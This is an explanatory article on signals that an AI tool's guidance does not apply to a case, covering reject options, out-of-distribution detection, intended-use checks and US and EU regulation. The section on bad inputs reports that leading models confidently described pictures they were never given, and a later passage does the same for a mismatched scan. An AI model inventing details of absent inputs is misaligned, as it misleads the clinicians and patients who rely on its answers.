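# Signals that AI guidance does not apply to a decision, and false positives in security, clinical and school decisions

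## What it means for AI guidance not to apply

AI systems now advise on many decisions about individual people, such as whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, whether a face on camera matches a police photograph, or whether a student wrote an essay unaided. Each system works on a certain range of cases. Outside that range, its output can be worthless but look the same as usual. An applicability signal is a warning not to use the AI's output, or to trust it less, in a particular case. Engineers have built such signals since the 1950s, when they were used in machines that read numbers off cheques.

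In an invented example, a company builds a model that sorts photographs of moles into "benign" and "malignant". The developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the diagnoses on thousands of photographs, all of moles. A nurse then photographs a rash on a patient's arm and runs the picture through the model. The useful output would be "not a mole", but the model can only choose between "benign" and "malignant", and it returns "malignant, 95%".

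### Four reasons why guidance may not apply

Guidance can fail to apply because the input is bad, the case is unlike the training data, the question lies outside the tool's purpose, or the case is familiar but ambiguous. Distinguishing these causes helps because each needs a different remedy.

A bad input misrepresents the patient. Blur can hide the ragged edge that marks a melanoma, and a hospital record may lack a blood test the model relies on. *Assessing Model Applicability*, a guide for clinical laboratories, gives the example of a blood panel with a sodium of 83 (healthy values are near 140) and a glucose of 1,500 (healthy fasting values are below about 100). Measurement errors and mislabelled samples can produce figures like these, and the remedy is to redraw the blood. Sometimes the input is missing altogether. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini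 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time, without expressing doubt. The same could happen unnoticed in a clinic if an upload failed.

The rash is an out-of-distribution case, meaning a case unlike the data on which the developers built the model. Nothing is wrong with the photograph. It needs a dermatologist, or a different model. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, list several ways in which such cases arise: no training set contains every situation, someone may craft an input to mislead the model, a sensor may break, or the world may drift away from the old data. (A broken sensor is also a bad input, so the categories overlap.)

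Cases to which AI guidance does not apply are common in dermatology. Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, report that hundreds of rare skin conditions together made up about 20% of the cases in one test of a Google model, though each was too rare for the model to learn separately. In the public ISIC 2019 benchmark of skin images, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belong to an "unknown" category that has no training images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* left those images out and tested on the other 6,191. This is a fair way to compare models on the eight known diagnoses, but the resulting accuracy figure is a poor guide to performance in a clinic, which cannot leave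 out a quarter of its patients.

Questions outside the tool's purpose are harder to catch, because the input can be perfect. Suppose the nurse takes a sharp photograph of an ordinary mole, and the doctor wants to know whether it has grown since last year. The model was trained on single photographs and has no information about growth. Inspecting the picture would not reveal the mismatch; somebody has to know what the doctor is asking. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), which guides regulators on models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, gives a real example. Some of these models predict how long half of a substance takes to turn into something else (primary degradation). A regulator who needs to know how long it takes to break down completely (ultimate degradation) cannot use that prediction, however accurate it is.

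The remaining case is ambiguity, where the picture is sharp, the question is right and the training data includes thousands of similar examples, but the picture still doesn't determine the answer. Some early melanomas, for example, look like benign moles. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that more training photographs do not help if the feature that separates the two is missing from the photograph. A biopsy might distinguish them. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), researchers found 823 magnified skin images that every one of their models misclassified. Their simulations put the expected number between 0 and about 3 if errors were random. The paper's title attributes the errors to ambiguity in the images. However, the simulations rule out only chance, and the researchers acknowledge that models with shared training data and similar designs could also fail on the same images.

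Other writers divide these cases differently. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, separates the limits of the model from poor data quality and from use outside the model's scope. The last category would cover both the rash and the question about growth. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies this scheme in software. One component assesses the quality of the input, another estimates the probability that someone is using the model outside its scope, and both can draw on information that the model never receives. The OECD comes closest to the fourfold division. It asks regulators to check that the input is correct, that the substance lies within the model's range, that the prediction is reliable and that it fits the purpose.

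### Why a model can be confident and wrong

The figure of 95% for the rash comes out of simple arithmetic. A typical classifier computes a score for each class, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. If the rash gets a score of 4 for "malignant" and 1 for "benign", the share for "malignant" is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7) ≈ 0.95.

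Scores of −6 and −9 would give the same 95%, because only the gap between them counts. The percentage therefore measures how much better "malignant" fits than "benign", not whether either fits. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that ordinary classifiers learn how likely each answer is for a given input, but not how likely that input was.

Distance from the training data can make this worse. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common family of neural networks, those built from units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score follows a straight-line formula. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually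 moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there each score changes at a constant rate, and unless two classes have identical formulas in that region, the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit and confidence approaches 100%. A system that withholds its output only when confidence is low will still give an output in these cases.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly cover images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a photograph therefore cannot lie infinitely far from the training data. They also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, instead gives nearly equal shares to all classes when the input is far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a fix for standard networks, which adds an extra class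 whose score outgrows the others far from the training data and so takes the share they would have had.

The model processes bad inputs the same way as good ones. Blur smooths the edge of a melanoma, and smooth edges are typical of benign moles, so the model can confidently label the melanoma "benign". When a question is outside the tool's purpose, the confidence may even be justified. A mole can have a 97% probability of being benign and still have doubled in size since last year. Ambiguous cases differ because the training data contain both answers for similar pictures. A well-built model then gives each answer a probability near 50%, and this low confidence is a usable warning.

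### Alerts and applicability signals

An alert is an output that singles out a person or case for action, such as "suspected melanoma". It is a claim about the world, and if that claim is wrong, the alert is a false positive. An applicability signal is a claim about the AI, such as "this model cannot assess this picture".

Designers can blur the difference in two ways. If they make the mole sorter return "malignant" whenever it has no good basis for an answer, because that seems safe, a patient with a rash gets an alarming result even though the software can't assess her skin. If they make it return nothing, the doctor may assume that nothing is wrong.

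A signal can accompany the output as a warning or replace it. Withholding an output that may be wrong is called abstention. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example in which the model Aya-Vision-32B was asked about opacities (pale patches on a scan) in front of the right kidney, but was given an unrelated image. The model answered that the patches appeared to be calcium deposits. A separate detector detected the mismatch and replaced the answer with "I cannot answer based on the given image."

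Signals can be wrong too, and there are two ways to be right and two to be wrong.

| | The guidance applies | The guidance does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| **The system gives a signal** | Needless signal: it withholds its output on a mole that it could have sorted correctly | Correct signal: it withholds its output on the rash |
| **The system gives no signal** | Correct silence: it sorts an ordinary mole | Missed signal: it calls the rash "malignant" |

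A missed signal is still a missed signal even when the AI's output happens to be right. If the model had called the rash "benign", it would have been correct, but the nurse would still have had no reason to rely on it.

In an invented example, a clinic runs 1,000 photographs through the mole sorter in one month, 950 of moles and 50 of rashes. Twenty of the moles are malignant, so the base rate (the share of all cases examined that have the condition) is 2%. The model flags 18 of those 20, along with 93 benign moles and 30 rashes. Of these 141 alerts, 18 are correct, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is 13%. The 30 false positives for rashes resulted from missed signals that the sorter did not apply. Those patients are told that their rash may be cancer, and they may have skin removed for a biopsy.

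The clinic then adds a check for unfamiliar pictures. The check withholds the output on 40 of the 50 rashes, 24 of which the model would have flagged. It also withholds the output on 19 moles that the model would have sorted correctly. Coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives an output, falls from 100% to 94%. The positive predictive value rises only to 15%, because most of the false positives were ordinary moles, which the check is not designed to catch. One of the 19 moles was a melanoma. Without the check, that patient would have had an alert the same day. Instead, her photograph waits for a dermatologist, and the harm from the needless signal depends on how long it waits.

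The clinic can make one error rarer and the other more common by moving the threshold, the score at which a system changes what it does. If a lower degree of unfamiliarity triggers the signal, the system misses fewer rashes and sends more moles to the queue. Choosing a threshold well requires some view of how much harm each error does. Roy and Ren gave their dermatology model a penalty of 1 for assigning a familiar diagnosis to an unfamiliar condition and 0.5 for abstaining on a familiar one, and they describe the figures as simplifications. A penalty of 0.5 for abstaining may be about right for a skin clinic with a short waiting list, but it would be too low for sepsis, where a delay of hours can kill.

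### Origins

The option to withhold an answer goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, who in 1957 studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn or smudged printing could make one digit look like another, and Chow considered undetected errors the most serious fault. His design had a channel for each character and another for rejection, which was selected when the evidence was ambiguous. In 1970, by then at IBM, he analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections, and noted that the machine would also reject some characters it would have read correctly. Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Chow assumed that every mark was one of the known characters, so his rule covered ambiguous marks but not letters from another alphabet. Later researchers added what *Classification with Reject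 Option* (2025) calls novelty rejection, for inputs from regions with little or no training data.

Chemists developed a similar idea for regulation. A model's applicability domain is the range of cases for which its developers have shown its outputs to be reliable. Under the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), every model that predicts toxicity or another property from chemical structure should have "a defined domain of applicability", because such models simplify and can be reliable only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms. Experience then showed that a valid model could still produce an unacceptable prediction for a particular substance, so since 2023 the OECD has also had principles for judging single predictions. Regulators should normally disregard a prediction for a substance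 that is clearly outside the domain, and they have to weigh the other evidence of reliability when the substance is near the boundary.

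## Stating in advance where the guidance applies

Before anyone uses a tool, its developer can write down where its guidance applies. For a medical device, this document is the label, and its core is the intended-use statement: who should use the device, on which patients and for what purpose. Developers often call a longer version, with details of the training data and test results, a model card. Outside medicine, makers of AI-writing detectors often set a minimum length for the text. A written limit does not by itself stop someone from using the tool on a case outside it, but software can enforce some limits automatically, and these checks are among the easiest applicability signals to build.

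Suppose a company sells hospitals a risk score that estimates the probability that a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. Its statement (invented here) might read:

- **Intended users:** doctors and nurses on general wards.
- **Intended population:** patients aged 18 to 90 on general medical and surgical wards.
- **Required inputs:** heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure from the past 4 hours; sodium, glucose and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) from the past 24 hours.
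- **Permitted ranges:** sodium from 100 to 180, glucose from 20 to 1,000.
- **Excluded conditions:** pregnancy, and care that aims only at comfort.
- **Uses warned against:** deciding whom to send home.

The exclusions follow from how the model learned. Healthy pregnancy lowers creatinine, so a value that is normal for other adults can be a sign of kidney trouble in a pregnant woman. Patients receiving comfort care rarely go to intensive care even when they are dying, so the model would learn to give them low scores. A low risk over the next 24 hours in hospital is weak evidence about a patient's risk during a week at home.

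### Turning the statement into checks

A programmer can turn several of these lines into checks that run before the model. If a patient fails any check, the software withholds the score and displays the reason.

| Limit | What the computer does | Message if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Age 18 to 90 | Calculates age from the date of birth | "Not tested on patients over 90" |
| General wards | Looks up the patient's unit in a list of approved units | "Not tested in this unit" |
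| Recent tests | Finds the latest result for each required test and its time | "No creatinine result in the past 24 hours" |
| Feasible laboratory values | Compares each result with a lower and an upper limit | "Sodium of 83 is implausible: repeat the test" |

Each message gives the reason, since a nurse can draw more blood but nobody can change a patient's age.

A record with no date of birth should fail the age check, since otherwise the patients with the emptiest records would pass most easily. The check for missing tests has to run on the original record. Many prediction programs fill gaps with a typical value from the training data, so a patient with no creatinine result gets an average one, and a check run afterwards finds nothing missing.

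*Assessing Model Applicability* suggests two sources for the laboratory ranges. Feasibility limits mark values that a real patient is very unlikely to have. Linearity limits mark the range in which the analyser's reading rises in proportion to the amount in the sample. Outside that range, the reading can be wrong even when the patient's blood really is extreme. The guide's example panel, with sodium of 83 and glucose of 1,500, also has potassium of 1.7 and calcium of 5, both far too low. Low salts with very high sugar suggest that sugar solution from a drip got into the sample.

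Ranges for single values catch only gross errors of this kind. If the solution made up a tenth of the sample, a healthy person's sodium would read about 126 and glucose above 500. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes could have both values, so the sample passes every check in the table. Detecting a suspicious combination requires statistical measures of similarity.

Tight ranges can also exclude real readings. A diabetic emergency can push glucose above 1,000, and the software would then withhold the score from a gravely ill patient. A better design would request a repeat test and prompt the nurse to assess the patient in the meantime.

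The time limit on tests involves a similar tradeoff. Suppose 400 patients are in the hospital one morning. Twelve fail the age or unit check, and another 68 have no creatinine result from the past 24 hours, so coverage is 80%. Extending the limit to 48 hours would include 50 of the 68 and raise coverage to 92.5%. Doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well, so many of the 68 signals were probably needless. But if one of those 50 patients developed kidney failure overnight, the score would use a result from before the failure. The developer can choose between the limits only by testing the model on results that are 24 to 48 hours old.

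### Limits that rules cannot check

The warning against using the score to send patients home is the hardest to enforce, because the software records who logged in and which patient they opened, but not what decision they are making. A manager who needs beds by noon can sort the ward by risk and send the lowest-scoring patients home first. The developer could leave the score off the discharge screen, which would discourage this but not prevent it.

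The rule can check for an excluded condition only if someone has entered it. If a record has no pregnancy code, the patient may not be pregnant, or nobody may have asked. A family may have agreed to comfort care an hour ago, with the decision recorded only in a typed note. The rule works best for patients the hospital already knows well, but staff need it least for those patients.

A wrong value can also be feasible. If a nurse swaps the labels on two tubes, each patient gets the other's results, and both sets pass the rules. The rules don't detect gradual change either. If the hospital opens a heart surgery programme and puts the patients on a surgical ward, their unit code is still on the approved list, although the model may never have been trained on similar patients.

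Familiar but ambiguous cases pass every rule too, because nothing in them is out of range.

### What US law requires

US and EU law on decision-support tools relies mainly on general statements. As of early December 2026, neither the US rules on clinical decision support and health-record software nor Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act require a tool to signal when its guidance does not apply to a particular person.

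In 2016, the United States Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, on four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from diagnostic devices, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must also work with medical information and support the decisions of health professionals. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not need to rely primarily on it, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A program that sorts photographs of moles fails the first condition, so it is a device. The risk score works from entries in the record, so it could qualify for the exemption if it meets the other conditions.

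Makers of prescription devices must supply a label listing the device's uses, contraindications and precautions. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the four conditions for exempting software. According to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency now expects developers of exempt software to provide clear, accessible documentation.

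The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that developers state the intended users, the patient population and the required inputs. It also recommended that the output show the clinician any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, which is close to a signal for the individual case. The 2026 version builds on these recommendations and is also non-binding, as Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* points out, so developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

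Health-record software has a separate regulator, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, ONC has required certified record software that offers a predictive tool to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists intended use and out-of-scope use among them, and says users must be able to reach a plain-language description through direct display, drill-down or a link. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) groups the facts into nine categories, one of which, "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers the tasks, situations and populations for which the developer warns against using the tool. This category is the nearest US equivalent of the invented statement above, but the description is the same for every patient.

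These disclosure rules remain in force until 28 December 2026. ONC repealed them in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the date in its review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, and notes that three of the rule's amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, also reports the end of the model cards. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed only 14, but it still ended the model card requirement.

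Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, summarises the dispute. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software.

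ONC is probably right that a nurse with a deteriorating patient will not follow a link to read about training data. That is a good argument for automatic checks, but to program them a hospital needs to know the age range, the approved units and the required tests. From 28 December, it may have to demand this information in its contract with the vendor, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The Regulatory Review would have kept the disclosures and suggested making them machine-readable. Software could then load the limits and check each patient against them, which would have addressed ONC's complaint better than repeal does.

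### What EU law requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the provider (usually the developer) to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups and the kind of input data the system needs. The provider can write all of this general information before any case arises.

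Article 14 deals more directly with individual cases. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies and decide "in any particular situation" not to use it. An applicability signal would help them do so. But the Article leaves the decision to a person and does not require the system to prompt it, so a provider could plausibly comply with good instructions, training and an override button. No regulator has yet had to rule on this reading, because the duties do not apply yet. For face identification at a distance, the same Article requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, with a possible exemption for the police. This checks the individual match, but does not show whether the photograph was good enough to search with.

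Both Articles were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation was published on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. It entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI within regulated products. Stand-alone systems include police face searches and software that grades students. Most high-risk medical AI falls under regulated products because European device law already covers it.

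The medical rules could still change before then. The European Commission may limit the Act where a sector's own law already contains similar requirements for AI, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

### Digital Similarity Analysis

Under all these rules, someone still has to compare a general statement with the individual patient. In 2026 the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposed automating that comparison for medical images. Its paper *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a voluntary tool called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a doctor uses a device, the tool would compare the patient's image with the images used to train and test that device.

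The proposal starts from the fact that many devices come with little evidence. It cites Windecker and colleagues (2025), who examined 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. About half had a reported clinical performance study, and a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave results by sex, and a quarter addressed age groups. A device without a clinical study may still have passed laboratory tests, but a doctor has little basis for judging which patients it suits.

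Paragon also cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who counted 182 recall events involving 60 of 950 devices. Of these events, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without clinical validation had more recalls per device. This is a reason for more testing, but it does not show that unusual patients caused the errors, since a software fault can also lead to a recall.

One existing remedy is certification by an independent laboratory. Paragon objects that the laboratory would need images from a very wide range of patients and scanners, and experts to label them, and that rural hospitals might not be able to afford the result. A certificate also describes the device as it was when tested, before later software updates, and reports average performance, which may not hold for a particular patient.

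Another remedy is for doctors to read a description of the training data and judge whether it covers their patient. Paragon doubts they would do this every time, given how often they neglect drug labels. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to disclose little. More fundamentally, such descriptions mostly cover age, sex and race, whereas the device responds to edges, textures and brightness. A woman of 60 may belong to a well-represented group and still have a scan unlike any in the training data, perhaps because her hospital uses an older machine.

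The same objection applies to what the ethicists Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) call selective deployment, using AI only for groups in which it performs well. For example, they would not use a breast cancer model on men if it was trained only on women. A program can check that limit with one line of code. Paragon replies that a group's poor representation in the data does not prove that a device will fail for a given patient, so a rule based on groups may deny some people a useful tool.

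Digital Similarity Analysis would instead combine four measurements into one score:

- how similar the patient's image is to the training images as a whole;
- what percentage of the training images are very similar to it;
- how similar it is to the test images as a whole;
- how similar it is to the single closest test image.

The test images would count for more because the manufacturer measured the device's performance on them. If the image were an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the device, require additional validation of its output, or use the output with less confidence. The last option is the easiest to choose but the hardest to do well, because the score doesn't show how much less confident the doctor should be.

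The first practical difficulty is access to the data. Manufacturers regard their training images as trade secrets, so Paragon proposes that they run the comparison themselves or entrust it to a private cloud service, to which hospitals would upload patients' images. Paragon predicts that manufacturers will cooperate because the tool would reassure buyers. That may be true of companies with broad data, but a company with narrow data would reveal this by taking part, and under a voluntary scheme it can decline.

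Someone also has to set the cut-off for an outlier. If it marks 5% of images as outliers, a hospital that runs 200 scans a day through the device gets ten warnings a day. A manufacturer that hosts the tool has an interest in fewer warnings. Paragon acknowledges that the cut-off requires empirical testing, but this undermines a main objection it made to certification, the cost of obtaining real patients' images with correct diagnoses attached. Researchers need many such images to find out whether the device makes more errors above a certain level of dissimilarity. The proposal does suggest a pilot in the US veterans' health system, which has 1,380 facilities and serves more than 9.1 million people. Most of them are men, so it would be a poor place to test the tool on mammograms.

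Paragon also argues that the tool would not need FDA approval, because it assesses whether a device is suitable and makes no diagnosis. This is debatable, because the exemption for decision-support software excludes programs that analyse medical images, as this one would. The argument therefore depends on the FDA accepting that the tool has no medical purpose of its own.

The most serious objection is that an image's similarity to the training images does not show whether the device will read it accurately. The proposal acknowledges that an outlier is not a prediction of failure, and a device may read an image from an unfamiliar scanner correctly. The reverse error is more dangerous. An early melanoma that looks like a benign mole resembles thousands of training images, so the tool would give no warning, and the doctor might trust a wrong answer more than without the tool. To protect trade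 secrets, the tool would also compare general visual features instead of the ones the device extracts, so it could rate two images as similar even if they differ in the detail on which the device's diagnosis depends.

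## Measuring how unfamiliar a case is

A patient can meet every written limit on a model's use and still be unlike anyone in its training data. To find such patients, developers compute a score that rises with unfamiliarity, and the software gives an applicability signal when the score passes a threshold. The score can come from the model's confidence, disagreement among several models, the patient's distance to the training data, or an estimate of how common similar patients are in that data. Developers can convert any of these scores into a conformal p-value, which gives a known rate of needless signals.

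These methods almost perfectly detect gross mismatches, such as a chest X-ray sent to a model for eye disease. They do much worse on patients who differ only subtly from the training data, and hospital staff are less likely to notice those patients without help.

### How researchers score a detector

Researchers test a detector by checking how well its unfamiliarity score separates a set of familiar cases from a set of unfamiliar ones. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar patients score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar patients score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower result means that the detector tends to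 score unfamiliar cases lower than familiar ones.

The AUROC covers all thresholds at once, but a hospital has to choose one. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar cases, then report the share of familiar cases that it flags needlessly. In the small example, catching both unfamiliar patients requires a threshold of 3, which also flags the familiar patient who scored 4, so the rate is one in three. Some papers reverse the measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass, then reports the share of unfamiliar cases that also pass. A rate of 60% can therefore mean that the detector flags 60% of familiar cases or that it misses 60% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the paper.

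A measure can have a respectable AUROC and still produce many needless signals. The table shows how the two are related when both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| AUROC | Familiar cases that get a needless signal when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|
| 60% | 90% |
| 79% | 69% |
| 93% | 33% |
| 99% | 5% |

### The model's own top probability

The cheapest score is the highest probability that the model gives to any answer:

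top probability = the largest p(c | x) over all classes c,

where x is the case and p(c | x) is the model's probability for class c. The software gives a signal when this number is low. It is essentially Chow's rule for smudged numerals, and any existing classifier can use it without further training. It catches ambiguous cases.

A check for low confidence misses a rash that a mole classifier confidently calls malignant. Cancer laboratories can have the same problem when they use a classifier to identify tumours from chemical marks on DNA. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that such a classifier can give a high-confidence answer for a tumour type absent from its training data.

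Top probability did particularly badly on intensive-care records. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) trained networks to predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They then corrupted the records of familiar patients by multiplying one value by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a misplaced decimal point might. For a plain neural network on one of their two databases, the AUROC of the top probability was 40.5% at a factor of 10, 27.1% at 100 and 14.2% at 1,000. The network's top probability tended to rise as the values became more extreme, as the theorem of Hein and colleagues would suggest. On the same network, the AUROC of a distance-based score rose from 68.5% at a factor of 10 to 89.2% at 1,000. Top probability did better on a transformer, a newer design, but reached only 71.3% at a factor of 1,000.

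Low confidence can also wrongly suggest that a case is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested models on photographs that show several objects, any of which could be the right label. The models were unsure about them, although the photographs came from the same collection as the training data. The AUROC for telling these photographs apart from pictures of objects the models had never learned was only about 60%, where 50% is chance.

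### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models built for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the training data determine the answer but may differ elsewhere, so disagreement suggests that a case is unfamiliar.

The standard measure uses entropy, which is 0 bits when a model is certain and 1 bit when it splits its probability evenly between two answers:

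disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

Suppose four models assess a photograph of a mole, and each gives a 50% probability that it is malignant. Each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average, so the disagreement is zero. The photograph is ambiguous. For another photograph, two models give 95% and two give 5%. The average is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The disagreement distinguishes the two photographs, while the average prediction does not.

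Researchers call the part of the uncertainty measured by disagreement between networks epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from limited knowledge. Training several large networks takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use Monte Carlo dropout instead. This method runs one network many times on the same case, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and treats the runs as an ensemble.

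*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested this on Mexican COVID-19 records. The researchers trained a classifier on successive quarterly batches and set the uncertainty threshold so that 95% of its predictions in each training period fell below it. On later patients, the classifier was consistently more accurate below the threshold, and its performance there hardly changed as the epidemic did. Patients above the threshold, whom the system flagged, accounted for most of the errors. How useful that is depends on how many patients were flagged. If 5% of later patients exceed the threshold, doctors can review them all. If the epidemic has changed so much that 60% exceed it, the flagged group would contain most of the errors even if the uncertainty score were unrelated to them.

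The members of an ensemble share training data, so they can also be wrong together. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), Anthony and Kamnitsas trained models to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays that showed no medical devices, then tested them on X-rays with pacemakers. Top probability and Monte Carlo dropout each detected the pacemaker images with an AUROC of 58.4%, and an ensemble of three networks did so with 59.7%.

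Li and colleagues point out that as the training data grow, models converge on the same answers and disagree less everywhere, including on unfamiliar cases. Four mole sorters trained on a million photographs of moles might agree closely about how to sort a rash. In a small test with photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the researchers found that the model's epistemic uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar photographs as the model was trained on more of the familiar ones.

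### Distance from the training data

A model's developer can also compare a new case directly with the training cases, without using the model's answers. Suppose the training patients have a mean temperature of 37.0°C (standard deviation 0.5) and a mean heart rate of 80 beats per minute (standard deviation 12), with a correlation of 0.6 between the two because fever speeds up the heart. A new patient has a temperature of 38.0°C and a heart rate of 60. Neither reading is more than two standard deviations from its mean, so a simple range check would pass both, even though few feverish patients have such a slow pulse.

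The Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, takes the correlation into account. The calculation starts by expressing each reading as a number of standard deviations from its mean:

z₁ = (38.0 − 37.0) / 0.5 = 2.00

z₂ = (60 − 80) / 12 = −1.67

With a correlation of r, the squared distance is

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²) = (4.00 + 4.00 + 2.78) / 0.64 ≈ 16.8.

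If the readings follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 99% of familiar patients have a squared distance below 9.21. This patient's squared distance is well above that, so the patient gets a signal. Another patient with the same temperature and a heart rate of 100 is just as far from each mean, but the middle term is −4.00 and the squared distance is about 4.3, so that patient gets no signal. Without the correlation, both patients would have a squared distance of 6.8 and neither would get a signal.

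The distance does not show that the model's output is wrong or explain why the pulse is slow. The patient may be taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart, or may have an infection that causes fever without much rise in pulse, such as typhoid.

For more than two variables, the same calculation uses matrices:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x lists the patient's values, μ lists the training means, and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how the values vary together. For images, developers usually apply the formula to features, the internal numbers that a network computes from a picture on the way to its answer. They measure the distance to the centre of each class and keep the smallest.

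A network computes features in successive layers, and how well a detector works depends heavily on which layer it uses. On the pacemaker X-rays, Anthony and Kamnitsas got an AUROC of 57.1% from the last hidden layer, which many earlier studies had used, and 75.1% from the best layer, but they needed the pacemaker images to identify that layer. In tests with artificial marks, a grey square and a white ring were easiest to detect at different layers, so a hospital that tunes its detector for one kind of unfamiliar feature may weaken it for another. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that Mahalanobis methods commonly do well when the setting of an image has changed and poorly when the image shows a new disease.

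More recent work has found that some of these failures occur because the formula discounts differences in directions in which the training data already vary a lot. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of factory parts. They trained skin models on about 25,000 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested the detectors on photographs of skin marked with ink. The Mahalanobis score detected red ink better than black ink, with an AUROC 31.5% higher, even though black ink looks less like a reddish lesion. The formula probably discounted the black ink because the network's features already varied a lot in the directions that colour affects.

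The researchers digitally recoloured the charts that appear in some photographs and found the same pattern, so other differences between the pictures are unlikely to explain it. On the real skin photographs, feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when the mark and the lesion differed in colour, while confidence-based detectors lost 1.5. Removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap, but finding those directions required example images with coloured marks.

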